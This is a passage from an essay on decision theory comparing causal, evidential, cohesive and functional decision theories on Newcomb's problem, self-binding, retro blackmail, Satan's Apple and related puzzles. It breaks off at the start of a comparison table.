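Lewis's reply implies that a rational agent could wish it were irrational. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this is not a contradiction, using an example he credits to the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one until he does. The man expects the robber will probably kill them all even if he obeys, to get rid of the witnesses. He swallows a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber gains nothing by making or carrying out more of them. What the man does under the drug's influence is still irrational, even though it was rational to take it.

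A causal theorist can describe the one-boxing rewrite in the same way. Installing the rule is rational because it causes the predictor to fill box B, but leaving $1,000 behind the next day is an irrational act that the agent has arranged to perform.

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed about acts of this second sort. He argued that people can often see through us, so it is in our interests to be trustworthy. He concluded that it is also rational to act on that disposition, by keeping a promise even when we know that keeping it will be worse for us. Parfit (2001) rejected the second step, arguing that it could be irrational to act on a disposition even when it is in our interests to have it and rational to cause ourselves to have it. He also objected that different dispositions can be in our interests at different times. By Parfit's standard, the hitchhiker in the desert should become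 someone who pays, but if it reaches the city still able to choose, it should keep the $1,000.

Parfit also explained why advice of this kind does not refute the theory behind it. He considered the theory that people have most reason to do whatever would be best for them. Some people's lives go worse because they are disposed never to do what they think would be worse for them. Parfit called the theory indirectly self-defeating in such cases, but argued that it does not fail on its own terms, since it does not require anyone to keep that disposition. The same reasoning applies to CDT, which does not require an agent to keep following it.

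Both sides agree about which dispositions make an agent richer, but when an agent has no way to bind itself, their disagreement is practical and not just about the word "rational". A hitchhiker that reaches the city unbound, for example, has to decide whether to hand over the money.

### One piece of advice before the prediction and another after it

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that the advice changes over time and consider this rational. In 2004, Burgess divided Newcomb's problem into two stages. Until the predictor has gathered her information, the agent can influence what she does and should commit itself to taking one box. After that, it should take both.

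*Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess, 2012) compares this to the toxin puzzle, in which someone offers a person a large prize for forming the intention tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow. The prize depends only on the intention, so when tomorrow comes, drinking the toxin gains the person nothing. Burgess concludes that someone can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it.

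If the agent were free to drop its intention to take one box, it would do so when it recalculated, so it needs a stronger commitment. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), describes this as turning one's future self into an automaton. When the boxes appear, the bound agent carries out the plan without deliberating. He concludes that a rational agent might end up taking one box but could not rationally decide to. On this account, CDT never gives conflicting recommendations for the same decision, because a bound agent has no decision left to make.

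Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance is a harder case for this defence, because the agent's preferences stay the same and it learns nothing relevant between its choices. The transparent box is empty. The opaque box contains $100 if an almost infallible predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 if correct and loses $75 if not, while a bet on "wrong" wins $75 if correct and loses $25 if not.

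| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, then bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, then bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, then bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, then bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

By the time it bets, the agent is almost sure that the prediction was right, so it bets on "right". Whether it took one box or two, it would have been $50 better off, whatever the prediction, by making the opposite choice and betting on "wrong". Ahmed argues that whatever supports the dominance principle for single acts supports it equally for sequences of acts. Since causal agents violate it for sequences, he thinks they are not entitled to rely on it in Newcomb's problem.

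Schwarz answers that an agent controls only its current choice and should treat its later choices like those of somebody else. Similarly, two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. He accepts that the best plan can differ from the best individual choices even when the agent's preferences never change. This position is coherent, but it means that the most intuitive argument for CDT applies only to one act at a time.

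Some philosophers think the agent should bind itself long before it hears of any predictor. Wolfgang Spohn suggests that we all become one-boxers now, in case we ever meet Newcomb's problem. Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, which has the same two boxes, but a demon has put the million in the opaque one only if she found that the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in this new case. If the demon is always right, committed one-boxers then get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000.

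With perfect predictors, being a one-boxer gains $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses $1,000,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. An agent that knows nothing about its future should therefore bind itself only if it thinks the original problem is more likely than the Revenge version, by at least one part in a thousand, and Schwarz sees no reason to think so. A reader of his post replied that people face something like Newcomb's problem whenever others decide whether to trust them, while predictors that punish one-boxers are rare. Schwarz answered that people in those everyday cases also care about integrity, their reputation and one another, and that the puzzles leave these concerns out.

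### Son-of-CDT

A causal agent that can write any rule for its later self does not choose a general rule to cooperate with copies and take one box. In Soares and Fallenstein's copying case, the agent will bind itself to cooperate before it is copied, but not afterwards.

The refusal is reasonable by causal standards. Suppose a programmer can edit one of the two programs after the copying and wants that program to do well. Soares and Fallenstein agree that the programmer should make it defect, which raises its payoff from 2 to 3 if the other program cooperates and from 0 to 1 if the other defects. A causal agent with a second chance to rewrite itself thinks of itself as this programmer. But the programmer is outside the game, whereas the agent's deliberation is running in both machines, so the copy will make the same edit as the agent. The causal agent knows this but disregards it because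 its edit does not cause the copy's edit.

Soares and Fallenstein derive a general rule from this. At any time t, CDT recommends becoming an agent that will always do what would have been best according to the causal calculation made at t. That calculation accounts for everything the rewrite can still affect, including later copies of the new code and predictions based on it, and treats everything else as permanently fixed.

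The rule has acquired the nickname Son-of-CDT. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes how it behaves in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor examined the successor, the successor takes one box. If she examined the original causal agent and worked out from it what the successor would do, the successor takes both. The copying case divides in the same way:

| What the other party works from | What Son-of-CDT does |
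|---|---|
| The code after the rewrite | Takes one box |
| The code before the rewrite | Takes both boxes |
| A copy made after the rewrite | Cooperates |
| A copy made before the rewrite | Defects |

The boundary depends on what the rewrite can causally affect, not simply on the date. The rewrite can't affect a prediction started ten years later from an old backup of the agent, just as it can't affect one finished the day before. The boundary also persists across later generations. According to Arbital, if the successor writes further agents, they will all care about when the first causal agent wrote new code.

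In a comment on the essay *Can you control the past*, two characters, Alice and Bob, decide on the spot to precommit to taking one box, just in case. According to the comment, they would take one box only if the predictor based her forecast on them after they had come up with their new theory. They would still ignore correlations that existed before the change.

A causal agent installs whatever rule has the best effects, and these depend on whom it expects to meet, so CDT picks out a less definite design than the nickname "Son-of-CDT" may suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards exactly those agents that always choose the alphabetically first action. A causal agent that expected to meet mainly such predictors would adopt the alphabetical rule. A causal agent becomes Son-of-CDT if other parties respond only to what it would choose.

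### A prediction made before the agent exists

Meacham considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. Even if the agent can bind itself perfectly to any course of action from its first moment, it can't affect what is in the box. A causal agent therefore never has a reason to bind itself to taking only one box, and it will probably get $1,000.

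Binding helps the evidential agent in the cases that causal theorists use against it. The agent can bind itself to taking one box before it sees into the transparent boxes, and to betting on the Yankees before the predictor speaks. Meacham considers, and later rejects, the principle that we should excuse every loss that only an agent unable to bind itself would suffer. He points out that under this principle EDT escapes these objections, while CDT remains exposed to his own. Keeping CDT and adding a power of binding therefore covers every Newcomblike problem that begins late enough for the agent to bind itself first, but not those that begin earlier.

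A causal theorist can reply that self-binding does not need to cover this case. Someone who lived before the prediction, such as the agent's parent or programmer, might have had a reason to produce a one-boxer, but the agent itself never had a chance to act before the prediction was made.

### Counterfactual and retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein argue that ignoring the distant past can still matter, because anybody who has an agent's original source code can start a new Newcomblike problem rooted in that past at any time.

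Their argument builds on the researcher with the computer virus, a case they call counterfactual blackmail. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays the $100 million to avoid losing $150 million, but if it had advance notice, it would bind itself to refuse.

The value of binding depends on how often the researcher makes a mistake. Suppose the researcher always blackmails agents that would pay, and blackmails an agent that would refuse with probability e. An agent that would pay loses $100 million, and one that would refuse loses $150 million × e on average, so binding is worthwhile if e is below two-thirds. The threshold is much lower in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, where a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 in damage. Refusing is the better policy there only if the blackmailer errs less than 0.1% of the time.

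Soares and Fallenstein then change one detail and call the result retro blackmail. The researcher now has a copy of the agent's original source code. After the researcher obtains the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent gets a chance to modify itself so that it will refuse to pay. The researcher knows this and has to predict from the original code whether the agent will take that chance.

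It would plainly be good to be an agent that uses it. The researcher would see from the original code that this agent was going to bind itself, and would not release the virus. But a causal agent considers the patch as follows:

| | Researcher predicts that the agent will bind itself | Researcher predicts that it will not |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the patch | No loss | Loses $150 million |
| Decline the patch | No loss | Loses $100 million |

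The prediction depends on the old code, which the agent can no longer change, so the agent compares the two rows within each column. If the researcher expects it to bind itself, no virus will come and the patch makes no difference. If the researcher expects it not to, the virus will come and the patch will stop the agent from choosing the cheaper option. Declining the patch is never worse and may be $50 million better, so it dominates accepting, just as taking both boxes dominates taking one.

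The agent would even pay to avoid the patch. Let q be its probability that the researcher's copy of it declines. The expected cost of accepting is then

$150 million × q − $100 million × q = $50 million × q

Soares and Fallenstein note that q can consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph. In that case the agent would give up $49 million to avoid the patch. It would then pay the blackmailer $100 million, losing $149 million in all, which it prefers to losing $150 million. An agent whose original code led it to accept the patch would have lost nothing.

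The $49 million figure holds only if the agent is certain whether the copy will accept. If it thinks the copy is equally likely to accept or decline, it will pay less than $25 million. If it thinks it might be the copy the researcher is simulating, its choice could cause the prediction, and even a causal agent might then accept.

Offering the patch earlier does not help. A causal agent would decline it even before the researcher had obtained the code, because the original code was fixed when the programmers finished it. Son-of-CDT declines too, because it was produced by a rewrite that happened after the original code was finished. An agent accepts the patch only if it treats its own decision and the copy's as a single decision, as TDT does.

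### Making the best of each step

The causal theorist answers retro blackmail by examining each of the agent's choices in turn. When the agent considers the patch, accepting would either do nothing or cost it $50 million. When the virus arrives, paying saves it $50 million. The agent never passes up an act that would have left it richer. It lost money because the researcher correctly predicted what the original code would lead to, and the agent had no say in what the programmers wrote. Schwarz compares practical rationality to making the best of the hand one was dealt.

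Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) strengthens the point by using a smaller sum. A blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin you and will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who pays, but not infallible, and you are certain that you will never be in such a situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse. People who refuse may well face less blackmail, but you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is not an option. He adds that this is not much of an objection, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

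Schwarz also questions whether agents that refuse to pay do better. Among agents that have received the demand, those that pay do far better than those that refuse. Refusers do better only if we count how often each kind of agent receives a demand, which is sensible for an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime. Schwarz grants that, by that measure, purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better if they followed a rule such as FDT, but this does not persuade him that the acts it recommends are right.

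He would instead advise the engineer to keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Twinky and her clone each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose Twinky minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if Twinky also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is now never the worse choice, and a causal agent with these preferences stays silent. Similarly, a causal agent proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to giving in will refuse a blackmailer, and others will learn not to blackmail it.

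Pride would also work against retro blackmail, provided it was in the original code. An agent that started out caring only about money would turn down pride for the same reason it turns down the patch. The remedy doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, which involves nobody to care about or be proud towards, and Schwarz says his well-designed agent would still take both boxes. He doesn't mind, since he thinks such situations practically never arise.

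A defender of CDT who accepts all this must also accept that a fully rational agent, free to rewrite itself in any way, may pay $49 million to remain open to a threat that a differently built agent would never receive. The defender must also accept that a programmer can be wrong to install CDT even if it is the right rule for choosing. Those who reject CDT on these grounds must defend refusing to pay even when the researcher has made a mistake and the virus is already running. The agent then loses $150 million instead of $100 million, although it knows that refusing will not prevent this threat or any other.

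## Making a plan and keeping to it

Defenders of CDT advise a hitchhiker that reaches the city without having bound itself to pay to keep the $1,000 it promised. Other philosophers think it should pay, because planning to pay was rational and a rational agent carries out a plan like that. If they are right, the agent only had to decide to pay, and never needed to bind itself or rewrite its decision rule.

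The hitchhiker's difficulty is an example of a dynamic choice problem, which need not involve predictors or copies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), an agent has such a problem when a series of choices serves its concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well.

### Resolute choice

One solution is resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent picks the best plan and carries it out, even where it would have acted differently if it had never made the plan. McClennen contrasted this with sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts what it will want to do later, discards any plan it expects to abandon, and picks the best of the rest. A causal agent that pays for a rewrite is making a sophisticated choice.

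McClennen argues in the chapter *The feasibility of resolute choice* that sophisticated agents will sometimes pay a modest fee for something they could do themselves. Suppose that, the day before Newcomb's problem, somebody offers to turn the agent into a one-boxer for $10,000. An agent that pays ends up with $990,000 if box B is full and loses $10,000 if it is empty. An agent that resolves to take one box, and does so, gets $1,000,000 or nothing. If the predictor responds to a firm resolution just as she responds to a rewrite, the resolute agent is $10,000 better off either way. This is a dominance argument like the one for taking both boxes, but it compares whole plans.

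*McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that the agent has to keep to a plan only if it can defend the plan both when it makes it and when it acts on it. It often can, because planning saves resources that it values at both times, such as the $10,000 fee. The hitchhiker in the city still prefers being alive and $1,000 poorer to being left in the desert. But it would rather be alive and keep the $1,000, which it can now do, so a critic will ask why it should follow a plan that has already served its purpose.

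### Gauthier's harvest

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) answers that question with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both will do better if they help each other harvest, but the neighbour will help him only if she expects him to help her in return. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't care how she fares. He is also a poor liar, and she is a good judge of sincerity.

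Once she has helped him, helping her in return would take effort and gain him nothing. If he decides each act by its effects from then on, he will not help her. He knows this in advance, so he cannot sincerely assure her that he will return the help, and they both harvest alone.

Gauthier's solution is to judge ways of deliberating before judging acts. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting the effects of both the acts it selects and those it makes possible. The farmer would like to give a sincere assurance and then break it, but he can't plan to do that, because a sincere assurance involves intending to keep it. The best plan he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it. Gauthier concludes that it is rational for the farmer to help his neighbour, even though by then he would be better off not helping.

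An objector, who Gauthier says might be Parfit, replies that the farmer should make himself believe that returning help is rational, although the belief is false. People can sometimes benefit from a false belief without that making it true. Gauthier accepts that this position is consistent. But it makes rational deliberation self-defeating, and he thinks we should not accept that if another account avoids it. He also denies that acts have a standard of success comparable to truth for beliefs. A causal theorist will reply that the effects of the act itself are such a standard, and will not be troubled that the theory is self-defeating in this indirect way. Gauthier has shown that his account is a possible alternative, but someone who already accepts Parfit's distinction has little reason to adopt it.

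He thinks an agent should keep an assurance only if, when the time comes, it expects to do better by keeping it than if it had never given any assurance. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50. If it is worth $100 to the buyer, he should still pay, because he is no worse off than if he had made no offer. Someone who promises to meet a friend, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, may break the promise. The hitchhiker pays because he expects to do better by paying than if he had never promised to.

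Threats usually fail this test. In another of Gauthier's stories, two farmers maintain a shared lane, and one threatens to stop if his neighbour stops. If she stops anyway and he carries out the threat, he has no usable lane. If he had never threatened her, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers to having none. So he shouldn't carry out the threat, and since he can foresee this, he cannot sincerely make it.

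Gauthier's test also undermines a one-off resolution to refuse the researcher with the computer virus. If the researcher mistakenly releases the virus anyway, refusing costs the agent $150 million, whereas an agent that had never made the resolution would have paid $100 million. The agent should therefore pay under this test, and the researcher can work this out from the agent's code.

Gauthier had earlier held that an agent should carry out a threat whenever it was reasonable to make it. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, recalls his own objection to the reasoning behind this view. Two people on a desert island can read each other's dispositions. One keeps trying to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb, so the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to kill them both unless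 he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore this threat and die, but he later revised his view.

The revision can make an agent miss a worthwhile exchange, as Gauthier illustrates with a riskier harvest. Without the neighbour's help, the farmer gets 5. If she helps and he returns the help, he has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0. Giving and keeping an assurance is therefore worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 to him, which is better than 5. But if he is unlucky, keeping it leaves him worse off than if he had never given it, so under the revision he would break it. The neighbour gets 10 if she helps and he returns the help, 0 if she helps and he doesn't, and 9 if she doesn't help. An assurance that he will keep only when he is lucky is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to her, which is less than 9, so she declines and he stays at 5.

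Gauthier proposes that the agent adopt a standing practice of making commitments and compare the whole practice with never having had one. The unlucky farmer can then rationally help, provided the practice has benefited him, or will benefit him, by more than he loses by helping today. A practice of refusing blackmail could be justified in the same way. But no practice can justify carrying out a threat so disastrous that it would wipe out all the gains, so an agent might expect to benefit from making such a threat yet be unable to make it sincerely. Gauthier concedes that no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them is best as judged from every point in time.

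### Satan's Apple and Meacham's cohesive rule

Gauthier's farmer must actually have given an assurance. Meacham offers a rule that requires no earlier commitment, and applies it to Satan's Apple, a case from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one after another, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The first piece has a utility of 1/2 for her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which has a utility of −10.

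At each offer, Eve reasons that accepting this piece won't affect which others she accepts. If she accepts infinitely many others, declining this one won't prevent the loss, and if she accepts only finitely many, taking this one does no harm. Either way she gains by accepting, so she accepts every piece. Her total is 1 − 10 = −9, whereas declining everything would have given her 0. CDT and EDT both lead her to this result. Nobody predicts or copies Eve, so a causal agent can have a reason to bind itself even without a predictor, at least when it faces infinitely many choices.

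Meacham's rule ranks complete strategies. A complete strategy assigns an act to every decision the agent could face, where a decision consists of the agent's beliefs, its utilities and its options at the time. The score of a strategy s is

CoEU(s) = Σ P₀(o if s) × U₀(o)

Here P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial credences (degrees of belief) and utilities, and the sum runs over all outcomes o. The agent finds the strategy with the highest score and performs the act that strategy assigns to its present decision. The "if" can be evidential or causal, as in the ordinary formula. Meacham called this committal decision theory in a 2009 draft and cohesive decision theory in the published paper. Wei Dai's updateless theory, also from 2009, similarly ranks policies by prior belief.

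Eve scores −9 if she accepts every piece, and 1 − 1/2ⁿ if she accepts only the first n pieces. No strategy is best, because if she stops after any finite number of pieces, she would have scored higher by accepting one more. Meacham therefore permits any strategy that scores close enough to the upper limit of 1, such as accepting only the first 100 pieces.

This permits Eve to stop but does not oblige her to. At every offer, some permitted strategy includes accepting the piece, so Eve could still accept them all by switching between permitted strategies. Meacham notes that the theories of McClennen and Gauthier do oblige her to stop if she planned in advance where to do so. An actual commitment can therefore still be useful for settling which of several good strategies the agent will follow.

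Eve can apply the cohesive rule even if she first hears of it halfway through the offers. She works out what her initial credences and utilities would have favoured and does that, whether or not she ever made a plan. Meacham points out that this takes no willpower or foresight. But it does make her choice depend on credences and utilities that she may no longer have, or even remember. He therefore gives another formula, which uses only her present state of mind:

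CoEU₂(s) = Σᵢ P(P₀ᵢ) × Σ P₀ᵢ(o if s) × U(o)

Each P₀ᵢ is a hypothesis about what her initial credences were, P(P₀ᵢ) is how likely she now thinks that hypothesis is, and U is her present utility function. If she is 70% sure that she began with one set of credences and 30% sure of another, she scores each strategy using both sets and averages the results with those weights.

Many people have asked Meacham why an agent should do what seemed reasonable by its initial credences when it now knows more. He answers in part that the agent does use what it has learned, because its initial credences select the strategy but the act that the strategy assigns depends on what the agent believes now. He also argues that the objection assumes the theory in dispute if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by present credences, and that the agent is already being reasonable if the word means following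 the cohesive rule. Meacham thinks we should accept the rule to the extent that its verdicts seem right.

The cohesive rule can recommend a strategy that the agent expects to abandon, because it scores each strategy as if she were certain to follow it. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. Going and staying sober has the highest score, so the rule recommends going, even though she believes she will probably drink.

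It is also unclear which credences count as initial. Using the credences the agent has at its first moment seems arbitrary, so Meacham prefers those it ought to have if it had no evidence. In the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett objects that this discards too much of what the agent knows. Following the philosopher Preston Greene, Barnett argues that one-boxers imagine choosing earlier, not choosing in ignorance, and that the agent should evaluate its policy using everything it now knows.

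### Spohn's reflexive theory

Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976, but came to see Lewis's reply, that the problem rewards irrationality, as self-pitying. Spohn (2012) argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that causal decision theorists have been drawing the wrong causal graph and so should take one box.

The usual graph shows the agent's choice as a single point. Spohn separates the act, such as taking one box, from the decision, the state of mind that causes the act. The resulting graph is reflexive, meaning the agent's model of the world includes the causes of its own action.

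He begins with a version of the toxin puzzle in which the prize is $10,000 and a brain scan at midnight checks whether the person intends to drink the toxin at noon. If the person waits until noon to decide, the decision affects only whether they drink, so they should decide not to. But if they decide before midnight, the decision affects both the result of the scan and whether they drink. Deciding to drink is then better, because they earn $10,000 and are sick for a few hours.

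Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If the agent's decision causes both the prediction and the act, deciding on one box is worth as much as rewriting the rule a day early, so an ordinary decision can replace the rewrite.

Spohn also shows how to turn a reflexive graph back into an ordinary one:

1. Remove the decision, and connect whatever caused it directly to its effects.
2. Draw an arrow from the act to each of the decision's other effects, even those that happened earlier.
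3. Erase every arrow leading into the act.

In Newcomb's problem this produces an arrow from taking one box to the earlier prediction. The arrow means that a single decision caused both, not that the act changes the past. The agent can then maximise expected utility in the usual way.

Spohn's view differs from EDT because he counts a correlation only when the decision itself is the common cause. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he agrees with CDT that the person may as well smoke. If the desire itself caused cancer in some way other than through smoking, a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke.

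His result therefore depends on what caused the prediction. In 1982 the philosopher Ellery Eells drew a graph in which an earlier factor causes both the prediction and the decision. An agent that already knows its own decision learns nothing more about that factor from its act, so it should take both boxes. Spohn agrees about Eells's graph but thinks the predictor can respond to the decision itself.

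The obvious objection is that people in Newcomb's problem start deliberating only when they are in front of the boxes, after the predictor has finished. Spohn replies that they may have been committed to one box all along and merely discover this by deliberating, just as someone can believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. An agent that was truly undecided should take both boxes, for the same reason that someone deciding at noon whether to drink the toxin should not drink it.

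Spohn also makes refusing to reconsider part of what "decision" means, so an agent that expects to decide again later has not yet decided. This answers the critic who asks why the agent should follow its plan once the money is in the box, but only because the definition excludes reconsidering. Schwarz could reply that an agent that cannot reconsider has bound itself, and that Spohn has only described binding in other words.

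Barnett objects that Spohn only sketches the rule for choosing between decisions. Spohn concedes that nobody knows the right general rule for several decisions in sequence, but the toxin and Newcomb problems each contain only one decision, so ordinary expected utility is enough.

Barnett's own version is simpler, though Barnett believes it is equivalent to Spohn's. The agent works out what being the kind of agent that takes each action in this problem would cause, and picks the best option. Barnett argues that such an agent would accept the patch in retro blackmail, because the policy it is choosing is its original source code, and that code causes the behaviour of the researcher's copy. Soares and Fallenstein hold that a causal agent cannot influence its original code, even if it chooses by policy. Barnett finds it incoherent to say both that the agent's decision will match the code and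 that choosing a policy does not take the code into account. A causal theorist can answer that the programmers chose the code, and that the agent is only finding out what they wrote.

### When the prediction predates the agent

Most of these theories fail in Meacham's version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. A resolute agent has no chance to make a plan before the prediction. Gauthier judges ways of deliberating by their effects, but an agent's way of deliberating can't affect a forecast made before the agent existed. In Spohn's theory, the agent's decision can't be a cause of the prediction, so whatever made the predictor accurate must come earlier, as in Eells's graph. If we calculate effects causally, all three theories favour taking both boxes. Barnett's theory gives the same result if the predictor studied the agent's parents or programmers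 rather than the agent's code.

The causal and evidential versions of Meacham's rule give different answers. The causal version recommends whatever a causal agent would have bound itself to at the first moment of its existence. The prediction was made before then, so the agent takes both boxes. The evidential version treats a strategy of taking one box as evidence that the predictor expected it, so it recommends taking one box. It does so even when the boxes are transparent, which Meacham lists as a counterintuitive consequence. However, an agent that already knew what was in the boxes when it came into existence would take both, unless "initial credences" means the credences it should have without any evidence.

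The evidential version also has trouble with the smoking problem, in which a gene present from birth causes both cancer and smoking. A strategy of smoking is a sign of having the gene, so, as Barnett points out, an agent that chooses policies evidentially gives up smoking for no benefit. That agent does get the million, whereas one following the causal version of Meacham's rule smokes but misses the million when the prediction comes first.

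## Timeless and functional decision theory: choosing the output of one's own algorithm

Neither version of Meacham's rule lets an agent both smoke and win the million from a predictor who made her forecast before the agent was born. Timeless decision theory (TDT) and its later form, functional decision theory (FDT), are meant to allow both with one rule. The agent considers what depends on the conclusion of its own reasoning. A forecast can depend on that conclusion, because a good predictor has to work out what the agent will conclude. The gene in the smoking problem is present or absent whatever the agent concludes.

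### Two calculators

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. Suppose you have inspected every transistor in each, and someone reliable has told you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You haven't done the multiplication, so you give each number a 50% chance. You should also give a 50% chance to both screens showing 669,186, since both machines are doing the same calculation.

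An ordinary causal graph would make that chance 25%. In such a graph, if you know everything about the causes of two events and neither event affects the other, learning the outcome of one doesn't help you predict the other. This holds for dice but not for the calculators. Even after you had examined both machines completely, seeing the screen in Mongolia would tell you what is on the screen on Neptune, because you knew all the relevant physical facts and were uncertain only about arithmetic.

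Yudkowsky therefore adds a point to the graph for the unknown answer to 678 × 987, with arrows running from it to both screens. The point represents something we don't know, and we can treat it as a cause in our calculations because learning its value would change what we expect to see on both screens. He does not mean that an abstract number physically affects the screens.

An agent's decision is also the result of a computation, and something else may carry out the same computation. Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. At seven o'clock the predictor copies Andy, shows the copy the two boxes, and fills box B only if the copy takes that box alone. At eight o'clock Andy makes his own choice. Andy and the copy are like the two calculators, so the graph needs a point for the output of Andy's reasoning, with arrows to the copy's choice and to Andy's.

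Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand rounds of Newcomb's problem, can easily predict that the next person to take only box B will find a million dollars in it. But when his own turn comes, he switches to a graph in which his choice has no connection with the predictor's forecast, and Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case.

The predictor doesn't need an exact copy of the agent. As a schoolboy, Gauss found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time, and a predictor may find a similar shortcut to the agent's conclusion. If the shortcut provably gives the same answer, one point in the graph can represent both computations. If it is reliable but not provably correct, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability of error. He admits that this is somewhat ad hoc, and that such graphs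 are not well suited to uncertainty about mathematics.

### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe copies down what a calculator in Paris displays and would have written something else if the display had been different. If that calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

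The two systems need not share a history either. Humans and aliens who discovered arithmetic independently could build calculators that agreed without any signal between them. The date also does not matter, since a sum has the same answer whenever someone does it. A forecast made before the agent existed can therefore depend on the agent's decision in this sense, provided the predictor worked out what the agent's decision function would return. If she used only statistics on age and education, the forecast does not depend on the function, and an FDT agent has no more reason than a causal agent to take one box.

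### The procedure

To choose by TDT, an agent goes through these steps:

1. Draw a causal graph of the situation.
2. Add a point for the unknown output of the computation that the agent is now running.
3. Draw arrows from that point to everything that depends on it, including the agent's own act, the acts of any copies, and any predictions.
4. Set the point to one of the available actions. Recompute everything downstream and leave the rest as it was.
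5. Calculate the expected utility of the result.
6. Repeat this for each action and take the one with the highest figure.

Yudkowsky's blog post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* condenses this into the advice to "choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The method is the same as Pearl's, except that the causal diagram has an extra node for this output. A timeless agent sets that node instead of the one for its physical act, which a causal agent would set. The extra node is further upstream, so its arrows may also lead to events that happened before the act.

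Step 4 involves a logical counterfactual, the supposition that a computation returns an output it does not return. A deterministic program can reach only one conclusion in a given situation, so all but one of the options it considers are impossible. Yudkowsky defends considering them on the grounds that the agent is still deciding and doesn't yet know which ones are impossible. Bob, by contrast, relies on a situation he can already see is impossible, in which he and an exact copy of him reach different answers to the same question.

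### The three formulas

EDT, CDT and FDT all maximise expected utility, and they differ in what they mean by "if the agent takes this action". Yudkowsky and Soares write them as follows, except that they use underlining where the third line has quotation marks:

- EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
- CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

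The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the agent's probability distribution over the ways things might be.
- x is what the agent has observed, and OBS is the variable for its observations.
- a is one of the available actions, and ACT is the variable for what the agent physically does.
- V is the utility of the outcome, and E is the expected value of what follows it.
- The upright line means "given".
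- G is the agent's graph. In CDT its arrows represent causes, and in FDT they also represent logical and mathematical dependence.
- do(…) means setting a point in the graph to a chosen value, after erasing the arrows that lead into it.
- argmaxₐ means the action a for which the expression after it is highest.

In quotation marks, "FDT(P, G, x)" names a point in the graph. The point stands for whatever FDT returns given beliefs P, graph G and observations x. The formula therefore refers to itself, but the agent can name the point without knowing its value. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem that shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

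Unlike CDT, FDT has the agent set the output of its decision function rather than its physical act. The two theories also handle observations differently. A CDT agent takes what it observes as given. An FDT agent's model has a separate variable for the function's output on each possible observation, and the actual observation determines which variable the agent sets. The agent does not treat the observation as fixed while it compares its options, so it can consider that a different decision might have led it to observe something else.

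The theories give these answers in four of the cases already described:

| | EDT | CDT | TDT and FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
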